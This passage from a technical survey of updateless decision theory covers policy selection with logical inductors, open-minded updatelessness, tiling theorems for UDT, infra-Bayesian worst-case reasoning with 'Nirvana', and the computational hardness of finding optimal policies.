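*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests the logarithm of n as one choice for f(n). With base-2 logarithms, an agent that acts on day 1,000,000 selects its policy using its beliefs from about day 20. It can use everything it has learned by day 1,000,000, but its early beliefs determine how it uses that information.

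Suppose the inductor can work out Omega's digit by day 500 but not by day 20. Both digits then look about equally likely when the agent selects a policy, so it chooses to pay. If the inductor could work out the digit by day 10, the agent would choose to refuse. With this method, the agent also takes one box in "agent simulates predictor", as long as the predictor has time to reproduce the early stage, and it refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

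In another of Demski's cases, a creator reads an agent's code and runs it only if the code shows that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. An agent that selects its policy before it knows that it exists will plant the flowers. If its initial information includes sense data or axioms about itself, it can infer that it exists, and it then has no reason to plant them.

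If f grows more slowly, the agent pays on easier digits, but it also selects its policy with less sensible beliefs and takes longer to settle on a good one. The method doesn't determine how fast f should grow, so Demski called it a "dirty trick", while noting that it solved more problems at once than any comparable trick.

Some failures remain no matter how slowly f grows. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. The agent experiments occasionally so that it can correct false beliefs about policies it would otherwise never try. If it had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if such a proof exists, crossing does lead to an explosion, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. From then on it avoids a bridge that it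 could have crossed safely. A slower f only delays the point at which the early beliefs include this proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted that it would work if a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth favoured crossing.

Policy selection also changes how the agent reasons about its own choice. Earlier researchers looked for one correct account of logical counterfactuals. Demski's agent instead goes back to a stage before it knows what it will do, and conditions on each policy as an evidential agent would. Different stages give different answers, and Demski sees no way to single out one as correct, though some come close to what people mean by "what would happen if".

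### Whether the trade-off has a solution

One commenter on Demski's post suggested adding further stages, so that an even earlier set of beliefs decides how to use the early ones. Another commenter, probably Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on an updateless theory for logical inductors, replied that this leaves the trade-off in place and called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". The agent's early beliefs are chaotic because it has updated on too little, and later it has updated on so much that it knows the digit. It could pick the right facts to learn only if it had already thought about them or had a lucky prior.

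An updateless agent can safely look at a coin because it can choose a policy for every possible observation beforehand and then act as planned. With mathematics, however, it has to calculate in order to choose a good policy, and the results of those calculations are information for which it had no plan. It also cannot learn everything first and then decide which facts to disregard, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. The argument doesn't rule out a choice of f that works well in the agent's actual world, and the same commenter thought people should look for such an f.

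Dai wrote in 2023 that he was not sure UDT was on the right track. One of the open problems he listed was how to make an agent updateless about logic.

### What the predictor holds fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether the mugging on a digit of π is a coherent problem. In the essay's version, Omega pays 2 dollars if the digit is 1 and asks for 1 dollar if it is 0. The agent is a logical inductor that already knows the digit when it selects its policy. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying and collects the 2 dollars, and Omega never asks it for money. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay and loses nothing.

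This succeeds only if the agent would still pay in the world Omega imagines, where the digit is 0. But it is unclear what the agent would believe there. The inductor's traders include rules that calculate π by well-known algorithms, by algorithms nobody has yet invented, and in encrypted form. Omega cannot alter the digit consistently without altering the rest of mathematics too. It might alter only the calculations it recognises. Then an inductor that relies on disguised calculations would still believe the digit is 1, and would pay in Omega's simulation. An inductor that relies on ordinary calculations would believe the digit is 0 and refuse. Omega would reward only the first, although in the real world both hold the same beliefs about the digit.

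The essay concludes that such problems are more about controlling the computation that the predictor runs than about caring about impossible worlds. This weakens the case for ignoring known mathematics only where the predictor needs an impossible world. A predictor that merely gives a copy of the agent a false report about the digit is running an ordinary program, and the agent's policy for that report still matters.

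The same essay shows when an agent should learn before it chooses. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it with 75 percent probability. Omega bases the mugging on the second bit, with the same stakes of 2 and 1. If the first bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.

| Policy | If the first bit is 1 | If the first bit is 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
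| Always pay | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.625 |

The agent therefore gains by looking at the first bit, as long as Omega keeps that bit the same when it imagines a different second bit. If Omega imagines a different first bit too, the agent may do better to choose before looking.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, reach the same result with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega shows the agent some trial tosses, then makes the toss that counts. On heads it asks for 10 dollars, and on tails it pays 100 dollars to an agent that would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same trial tosses, UDT1.1 pays as long as its estimate of the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the trial tosses it might have shown, UDT1.1 pays regardless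 of the tosses it saw, because the coin is fair on average. In both versions UDT1.1 uses the evidence exactly as much as Omega does, without a special rule about what to ignore. It can do so only because its prior correctly describes how Omega predicts.

### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) examines what happens when an agent cannot count on its prior in this way. It begins with a mugging in which Omega comes back every week and always refers to the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for 100 dollars each week, and if it had landed heads, Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars for each week it predicted the agent would pay on tails.

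Judged by the prior, paying each weekly demand is worth 4,950 dollars. After a year, an agent on the losing side has paid 5,200 dollars and received nothing. On the winning side it would have received 520,000 dollars. The average is a gain of 257,400 dollars, or 52 times 4,950, so an updateless agent has no more reason to stop in the last week than in the first. This assumes that the agent values every dollar equally.

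Demski expects readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π. The feeling does not refute UDT, because anyone who made the first payment for UDT's reason still has that reason a hundred weeks later. His main argument is about how the agent got a suitable prior. A real agent starts with a broad prior and has to learn that it is facing Omega. Analyses of counterfactual mugging assume that nothing else in this prior affects the decision.

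Suppose the prior gives a 50 percent chance that the agent lives in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy matches that of an agent that updates. If their reward is larger than what Omega offers, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. A broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some weight to a great many such worlds.

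Demski therefore considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses using the probabilities it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t), and f(t) must grow without limit. Let f(t) be t/10, in weeks, and suppose the agent learns the result of Omega's single toss in week 1. From week 10 onwards, its prior includes the result, so it stops paying, having lost 900 dollars. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, the prior never includes the current toss, so the agent goes on paying. The agent also eventually stops giving weight to the lizards.

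This agent is dynamically inconsistent. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted that the agent would pay only nine times, and would have given it 90,000 dollars in total instead of 10,000 dollars a week forever. At the start, the agent would like to commit to never stopping its payments. Demski has an imaginary opponent raise this objection and add that UDT departs from the best local action only when its prior gives it a good reason. He answers that a reason in the prior is good only if the prior is good. An agent that can see this problem with its prior may want to rewrite itself too.

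He also sketches a way to justify paying for a while and then stopping, in which the agent's versions in the two branches bargain over a policy. For example, if each starts with 500 dollars and Omega comes five times, they choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final amounts.

| Payments | Winning branch | Losing branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
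| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Demski admits the analogy is loose, because the agent in the losing branch gets nothing from the bargain and would have no reason to enter it. He imagines the mugging as part of a larger agreement among many hypotheses.

### Hypotheses the agent had not considered

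Demski was defending an idea from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which considers agents that have never thought of some possibilities. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior, without conditioning the prior on what it has observed. Macé and colleagues worry that early artificial general intelligences might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals, before they have thought of everything relevant.

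Their test case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice sees what the other driver does before she acts, but the other driver predicts her policy. She loses 10 if both dare, 1 if only the other driver dares, and nothing if only she dares. A normal driver swerves after predicting that Alice would dare either way, and dares after predicting that she would swerve in response. A "crazy" driver always dares. If p is the prior probability that the driver is crazy, always daring is worth −10p to Alice. Swerving whenever the other driver dares is worth −1, which is better if p exceeds 1/10.

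Suppose first that Alice has always assigned a probability of 0.05 to the other driver being crazy. Daring has an expected value of −0.5, so she plans to dare. She then sees the other driver dare. A normal driver would have swerved, so this one must be crazy. An updating agent would now give way, but an updateless Alice follows her original plan and crashes.

Now suppose she had never thought of crazy drivers. When the other driver dares, the possibility occurs to her, and she asks what probability she should have given it before the game. If her answer is 0.05, she still dares and crashes. If it is 0.2, daring is worth −2, so she gives way. Seeing the other driver dare made her think of the hypothesis, but she must not count it as evidence for the hypothesis.

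The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply. Just after meeting a crazy driver, Alice has to judge how likely such drivers were beforehand. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles should set such priors. Treating the two kinds of driver as equally likely would give 0.5, while considering how evolution shapes drivers might give another number. One popular rule for adding a new hypothesis keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones fixed. However, it does not determine how probable the new hypothesis should be, and critics have shown that a new possibility can change those ratios.

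Open-mindedness also lets a normal driver exploit Alice. If she would give crazy drivers a probability above 1/10 once she thought of them, a normal driver can make her think of them, and so give way, by daring. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues define a second version that keeps to the old plan whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way. Under that version Alice crashes into every crazy driver, so they prefer the first, even though an opponent can sometimes exploit it.

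Under their rule, the agent must still make the weekly payments to Omega, because it had considered both results of the toss from the start. The rule would also do little for UDT-AIXI. A universal prior already gives weight to every computable hypothesis, including the ones about crazy drivers and lizards, so none of them could be new to the agent.

Demski's defence extends the idea to uncertainty about which prior is right. He imagines people who know exactly what they value and want to build a machine that follows UDT, but have only narrowed down their own prior to two candidates. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one, they will want the machine to find out which is correct and update on the answer. Demski thinks that any agent still working out which prior it endorses is in a similar position. He is not sure how to distinguish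 the facts an agent should update on from those it should not. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the approach only as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating.

A commenter on Demski's defence proposed instead that the agent stay updateless about physics but learn about logic. Taken literally, this means the agent would pay every week in the coin case but eventually stop paying in the case that uses a digit of π.

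### Letting evidential decision theory choose its successor

In 2025, Wyeth argued further against permanent commitments in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He accepts that consistency matters, but thinks UDT takes it so far that an agent may stay wrong forever. He thinks being updateless about logic makes this worse, since the agent may then follow a bad policy permanently just because it was once mistaken about mathematics, and he would not build a robot that way.

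Part of this criticism applies to every agent that plans with a broad prior. The commenter who wanted agents to learn about logic compares the problem to traps, which are actions that nobody can undo. An agent that avoids suspected traps has to trust its prior, so it never finds out whether some of them were opportunities. AIXI does the same under a dogmatic prior, but it can drop a hypothesis that its observations have refuted, which an updateless agent can't do.

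Wyeth's alternative, known as "Son of EDT", starts with an agent following evidential decision theory. The agent uses everything it knows to choose a whole policy for its future self, and may rewrite its own code to carry out the policy. If it expects to meet Newcomb's problem, it makes itself into an agent that takes one box. If it thought of counterfactual mugging before the coin toss, it would commit itself to paying Omega. In Nesov's original version, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, it would refuse to pay unless an earlier commitment happened to cover the case. Wyeth considers it reasonable to ask only that an agent do well on problems it could anticipate.

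He concedes that this agent may share UDT's difficulty, because if it can rewrite itself from the moment it is created, it may bind itself when it knows almost nothing. He hopes it would have to do a good deal of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, so that its commitments would at least rest on better logical beliefs. He compares the danger to giving a newborn a screwdriver to modify itself with, and blames the situation more than the decision theory. Another drawback is that the agent may go through a series of obscure modifications and end up with a policy that no simple theory describes.

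### Agents that endorse their successors

A decision theory "tiles" if an agent that follows it does not want to change how its later selves decide. Demski's imaginary opponent had assumed that UDT tiles, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem proving it. A year later, Demski and colleagues gave the first such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

Their theorem for UDT1.1 assumes that the problem is fair, in the sense that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. Take any policy π that includes an act of self-modification. Replace the act with one that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, and write the behaviour it would have caused directly into the policy. The new policy, eff(π), leads to the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Fairness then gives

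E(u | the agent follows π) = E(u | the agent follows eff(π)),

so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies the agent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. UDT1.1 fixes every action in a single calculation, so no earlier self has to rely on the judgement of a later one. A real agent has to do new thinking when a situation arises, and its earlier self cannot foresee the result.

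They therefore turn to UDT1, which chooses each action separately, and call it UDT 1.0. One simple theorem assumes outright that the agent faces no coordination problem of the kind that defeats UDT1 with two copies. A more detailed theorem lets the agent know that its later self will follow UDT1, but not which action this will produce. It shows that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modification, on these assumptions:

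- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation.
- Forcing a response has the same value as learning that the agent would have given it anyway.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent's estimate of the result of choosing the best action is at least as high as the value of that action.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The theorem also requires probabilities that can refer to themselves.

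Every expectation in these theorems uses the same prior. The theorems show that, judged by that prior, an updateless agent has no reason to replace itself with one that uses a different rule. This would hold even if the prior favored absurd hypotheses. The theorems therefore answer the worry that UDT might undermine itself, but they don't address Wyeth's charge that the agent might stay wrong.

The theorems also do not yet cover agents that are uncertain about mathematics. For such an agent, Demski and colleagues propose treating all its beliefs together as the observation to which a policy responds. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements on any day, and a statement that lists all its later beliefs is far longer than any of these. Sam Eisenstat has proposed additional rules that extend an inductor's probabilities to such long statements, so that the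 agent's changes of belief again count as Bayesian updates. Even with these rules, the agent would need sensible beliefs about what follows from each of its possible responses. Demski and Soto had earlier defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it did not lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues judge that it was not very good.

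## From 2020: weighing outcomes by the worst case

Logical induction gives an agent provisional probabilities for facts it has not had time to work out. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent may leave some questions without a probability. The agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one and picks the policy whose worst expected utility over the set is highest. Appel, writing as Diffractor, presented the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and credited Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems.

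### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

AIXI is too complex to appear among its own hypotheses. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy said that any agent that has to work with all its hypotheses is too complex to be included in them, and so is a world that contains predictors of the agent. She and Appel wanted a theory that could handle this without a reflective oracle.

Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain, wrongly, that the world is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. She instead lets a hypothesis describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the agent sees an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while no program generates the odd-numbered ones. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they predict about the odd bits. If the agent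 may bet a dollar on each bit or pass, then in the worst case a bet on an even bit wins a dollar and a bet on an odd bit loses one, so it bets only on the even bits. A single distribution would have to give the odd bits probabilities too, and these might be badly wrong.

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian. Kosoy combines it with ordinary uncertainty, since the agent also has a prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis Θᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy π is

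V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min(e in Θᵢ) E[U | e, π],

where the minimum ranges over the environments e that the hypothesis allows. The agent averages over hypotheses but assumes the worst within each one.

Learning therefore has a different aim. If the environment has one of the properties in the agent's prior, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that property guarantees, even if it never discovers the true environment. Appel's companion post, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), shows that if some policy can achieve this for every property in a collection, so can the best policy under any prior that gives each of them some weight. The result applies to agents that care enough about the distant future for early mistakes to matter little. It does not help with traps, where an early mistake does lasting damage.

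### Hypotheses that fix the prediction

The environments in these sets respond only to actions, as AIXI's do, but a predictor responds to a policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent the predictor as a family of environments, one for each policy it might have predicted. If the agent ever departs from the policy predicted in its environment, it reaches "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome with infinite reward. The worst case for a policy therefore never includes a false prediction that the agent could expose.

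Newcomb's problem needs two such environments.

| Environment | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one box, opaque box full | 1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Omega predicted both boxes, opaque box empty | Nirvana | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the two missing entries would be 1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the opaque box is full and 0 for taking only the opaque box when it is empty. The worst case would then be 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

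In this problem the agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent that gives no weight to mistaken predictions, but it does not consider what its action is evidence for. It also does not need a theory of what would happen if its algorithm returned something else, because each environment already contains a definite prediction.

The device requires deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomize must choose an input to a random number generator in the environment, and it may be unsure whether the generator is reliable or whether a predictor can read it. Requiring deterministic policies avoids the difficulty Appel met in UDT-AIXI, where two queries to the same policy could return different actions.

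### An update that keeps the value of other branches

An agent that compares worst cases can become inconsistent even without a predictor. In one of Diffractor's examples, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads" if the coin came up heads, and 0.5 for either answer if it came up tails.

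Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" after tails, which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The coin then comes up heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst cases are equal. They differ in the original calculation, shown below, where the first term in each sum is the expected reward from the tails branch.

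| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent with a single distribution could drop the first term, because it would add the same amount to both answers. Here the term differs between environments, so it affects which environment is the worst case for each answer.

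Kosoy and Appel therefore represent each member of the set as a pair (m, b). The measure m assigns weights to complete histories, and the number b is an amount of utility already settled. The value of a policy under the pair is the weighted sum of utilities under m, plus b. At the start the weights in m sum to one and b is zero. When the agent observes h, each pair changes as follows:

- m keeps its weights on the histories that begin with h and loses all the others;
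- b increases by the expected utility, under the old m, of the histories that do not begin with h.

The agent then rescales by subtracting one constant from every b and dividing every m and b by another, so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which leaves COPY with a b of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS with a b of 0. "Heads" now has a worst case of 0 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, so the agent says "tails". The divisor replaces the observation's probability in Bayes' rule, and equals that probability if the set has only one member. Unlike Bayes' rule, this update requires the agent to know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches.

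The same calculation makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. In one environment, the prediction is that the agent will pay after tails, and in the other, that it will refuse. After tails, b is ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 dollars in the first environment and 0 in the second. Paying costs 100 dollars in a branch that keeps its original weight of one half. The values below omit the rescaling, which does not affect the comparison.

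| Choice after tails | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | Nirvana | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

The two policies had these values before the toss. If the agent had forgotten b, the worst case would be −50 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it would refuse.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves in general that, if the agent's behaviour in other branches stays fixed, the updated values rank continuations after h in the same order as the original values. The agent has an update rule, but its choices remain updateless because refuted outcomes keep their full weight through b. The rule does not find the best whole policy by itself, so the two selves in Appel's stag hunt could still go on hunting rabbits.

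The post interprets the scale of m either as the probability that an environment exists or as how much the agent cares about it. The mathematics does not settle the earlier dispute about what the weights mean.

### Predictions that the agent cannot refute

Nirvana excludes a false prediction only if the agent has some chance of showing that it is false. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the first box always holds 1 dollar. Omega puts 100 dollars in the second if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. With a perfect predictor, this policy earns 100 dollars.

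In the environment where Omega has predicted that the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, the large box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as its policy requires. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana. The worst case for its policy is therefore 1 dollar, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

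A small chance of error removes the problem. Suppose Omega fills or empties the large box contrary to its rule with probability ε. The wrongly predicted agent then sees a full box with probability ε, takes it alone and reaches Nirvana. Any positive chance of an infinite reward excludes this environment. The worst case becomes the environment with the correct prediction, which is worth 100(1 − ε) + ε, or 99.01 dollars if ε is 0.01. With the same ε, a finite Nirvana would have to be worth more than 9,802 dollars to have this effect, and even more if errors were rarer.

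Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if a mispredicted agent always has some chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. Newcomb's problem with a closed box, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal even with a perfect predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time whatever Omega has predicted. A problem is acausal if a false prediction can keep the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. This happens when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible. Parfit's hitchhiker is acausal if the driver never errs, because a traveller wrongly expected not to pay would stay in the desert and could never prove the driver wrong.

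The theory can still represent an acausal problem if it drops the requirement that hypotheses be sets of ordinary environments. A belief function assigns to each policy the set of distributions over histories that might result from it, so it can leave out the histories that a perfect predictor would prevent. Another method adds an infinitesimal chance of exposure where there was none, which makes Nirvana effective again. The agent chooses exactly as UDT does when its belief function is built from a single policy-dependent environment. When the function is built from several, the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

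This theorem also applies only if changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present. It covers an Omega that fills a box now if it predicts one-boxing in the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires one-boxing in every round forever. Kosoy and Appel had not yet covered problems in which the agent forgets its own history.

Kosoy told Filan that updateless decision theory had no formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The theorem gives a precise definition for a broad class of problems, but it starts from environments that already specify what happens under each policy. Dai had left that specification to the mathematical intuition. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* admits that its solutions are "cheating, in a sense", because they assume the agent already has the right hypothesis, and says that whether an agent could learn one is a more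 interesting question.

In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb (2025) takes up that question for problems that repeat. Her agent minimizes a loss between 0 and 1. If the agent acts against the predicted policy, that branch ends in a logical contradiction and its probability disappears. Missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome without the need for an infinite reward. In her version of XOR blackmail, there is a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. The worst expected loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

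Repetition makes up for the finite reward. In a pseudocausal problem, each false prediction that raises the agent's loss above the optimum has at least some fixed chance of producing a contradiction. If that chance is 1 percent, less than 1 percent of the original probability remains after 500 such predictions. The worst case can therefore include harmful false predictions in only a small share of a long series of episodes. To keep its regret low, meaning its shortfall from what the best policy would have achieved, an agent with the right model among its hypotheses must come to refuse the blackmailer and to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

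### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent that can represent a predictor may still not know where in the physical world its own algorithm is running. Kosoy's 2014 metrics addressed this problem, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses her later approach. Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism describe the physical universe and the results of computations together, rather than what arrives on the agent's input channel. A universe counts as running a program if the universe would be different had the program's output been different. The agent can then look for its own algorithm in physics without a separate rule that connects its inputs and outputs to particular wires. Christiano's Model 1 was at a disadvantage because it needed extra code for such a rule. An awkward consequence of the approach, known as the monotonicity principle, is that an agent cannot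 prefer that some computation not run, even one that simulates suffering. David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that this is a problem for the theory. LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, includes an April 2025 proposal by Marcus Ogren for a non-monotonic version.

### The price of caution

An agent that prepares for the worst may pass up good opportunities because of unlikely dangers. In the earlier example, a predictor asks for 1 unit of utility in one world and gives 10 in another. The priors based on two universal machines favored the world where it asks by 8 to 1 and 16 to 1. Paying has an expected value of 2/9 under the first prior and −6/17 under the second. An agent that treats both priors as one Knightian hypothesis compares −6/17 with 0 and refuses. It doesn't have to choose between the two machines, but its decision rests on the prior that makes paying look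 worse, and someone still has to decide which priors belong in the set.

Diffractor answers that the worst case is only a lower bound, and that an agent will do better than this if its world is not an adversary. The agent also assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, so it can still learn that its world has a more specific property, which guarantees it a better result. But even when the agent beats the bound in a friendly world, a less cautious policy might have done much better there.

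Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured this drawback in what they describe as the first working implementation. In their main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

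| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

If most worlds are risky, caution protects the agent from a badly wrong prior but gives it no advantage over a correct one. If most worlds are safe, caution greatly reduces reward. Each pull of the worse arm then loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The Bayesian agent still does better when its catastrophes are counted, since losing 1,000 at a rate of 1.5 percent averages about 15. The cautious agent also avoids the arm that could show it the world is safe, much as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior.

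In a second experiment, the chance of a reward may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, even if the first has been giving more rewards, because the second guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret is lower than that of the Bayesian agents in the experiment, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also take the second arm.

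Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the opaque box is worth 10q dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10q, so taking one box is better when q exceeds 0.55. The agent switched to one box at that point. Its designers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to resolve. The experiment shows that the program can evaluate policies when rewards depend on them, but it does not test whether an agent could discover a predictor.

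Theoretical work has gone further in some settings. For one class of bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, Kosoy derived a bound on regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The regret of Aryal and colleagues' agent, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their program handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which one choice does not change the situation for the next. They leave planning over several steps to future work. Kosoy has also suggested how to construct an infra-Bayesian counterpart of Solomonoff's prior, which a universal agent of this kind would need.

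## From 2024: an updateless agent with limited computing power

UDT1.1 defines the best policy but gives an agent no practical way to find it. After a winter of trying to help Demski and Soto formalise UDT, Diffractor (Alex Appel) began a series of posts, starting with *UDT1.01* (2024), on a rule that a computer might one day follow. The rule improves one action at a time, as UDT1 does, instead of searching for the best whole policy. It is meant to keep most of the benefits of choosing in advance.

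### The number of policies

The agent in the first posts lives for n steps. Its possible histories of observations form a tree of depth n, and it takes an action at every node except those at the very end. The environment e receives the whole policy π and the history so far, and returns probabilities for the next observation. A function U gives each complete history a utility between 0 and 1. UDT1.1 then becomes a single line:

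π* = arg max(π) E[U | π, e]

With two actions and two observations, the number of policies grows as follows.

| Depth of the tree | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Each further step roughly doubles the decision points and therefore roughly squares the number of policies. An environment may also respond differently to every policy, so writing one down at depth 5 requires one probability for each of 31 histories under each of 2.1 billion policies, or about 67 billion numbers.

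A cleverer search does not help in general. Suppose an environment gives utility 1 to one policy and 0 to all others, including those that differ from it only after a history that will never occur. Trying a policy and getting 0 rules out only that policy. If every policy is equally likely to be the favoured one, the search at depth 5 takes about a billion attempts on average, whatever order it tries them in.

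An agent that could read the environment's code might find the favoured policy written there, but in general a complete description is not enough. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, studied games whose only player may forget past moves or be unable to tell two situations apart. An agent is in this position if it cannot tell whether it is real or a predictor's simulation. They proved that finding the best strategy in advance is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also quickly solve MAX-3-SAT and many other problems for which no fast method is known. Approximating the best strategy is hard too. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a version of this result in which the task is only to distinguish games where some strategy reaches a target value from games where every strategy misses it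 by a fixed margin.

### Knowledge hidden in the prior

Diffractor thinks research on UDT stalled for a decade because researchers ignored a basic point of learning theory, that some sets of environments are too rich to be learnable. A set is learnable if some agent eventually does well in every environment in it.

There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and each either has or lacks some property. If the property could be distributed over them in any way, a learner that has checked 1,000 strings still has about 16.8 million possibilities left for the other 24, and cannot predict which of those have the property. If the learner knows that a string has the property exactly when a particular one of its bits is 1, it can find out which bit by checking four well-chosen strings.

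An environment that reacts to policies assigns a utility to each policy in the same way. If any assignment is possible, testing a billion policies gives the agent no information about the next one. A real agent is even worse off because it has only one life in which to experiment.

UDT1.1 only seems to avoid the problem by choosing before it has observed anything. Its formula starts from e, which already contains the 67 billion numbers. The agent has not learned them, and the theory does not explain where they come from. One objection is that an agent that learns which predictors exist, and how well they predict, is just updating. Diffractor replies that this objection looks strong only because nobody has specified the prior that would make the learning unnecessary. On this view, anyone who finds a prior with good provable properties will have put most of its weight on a much narrower class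 of environments.

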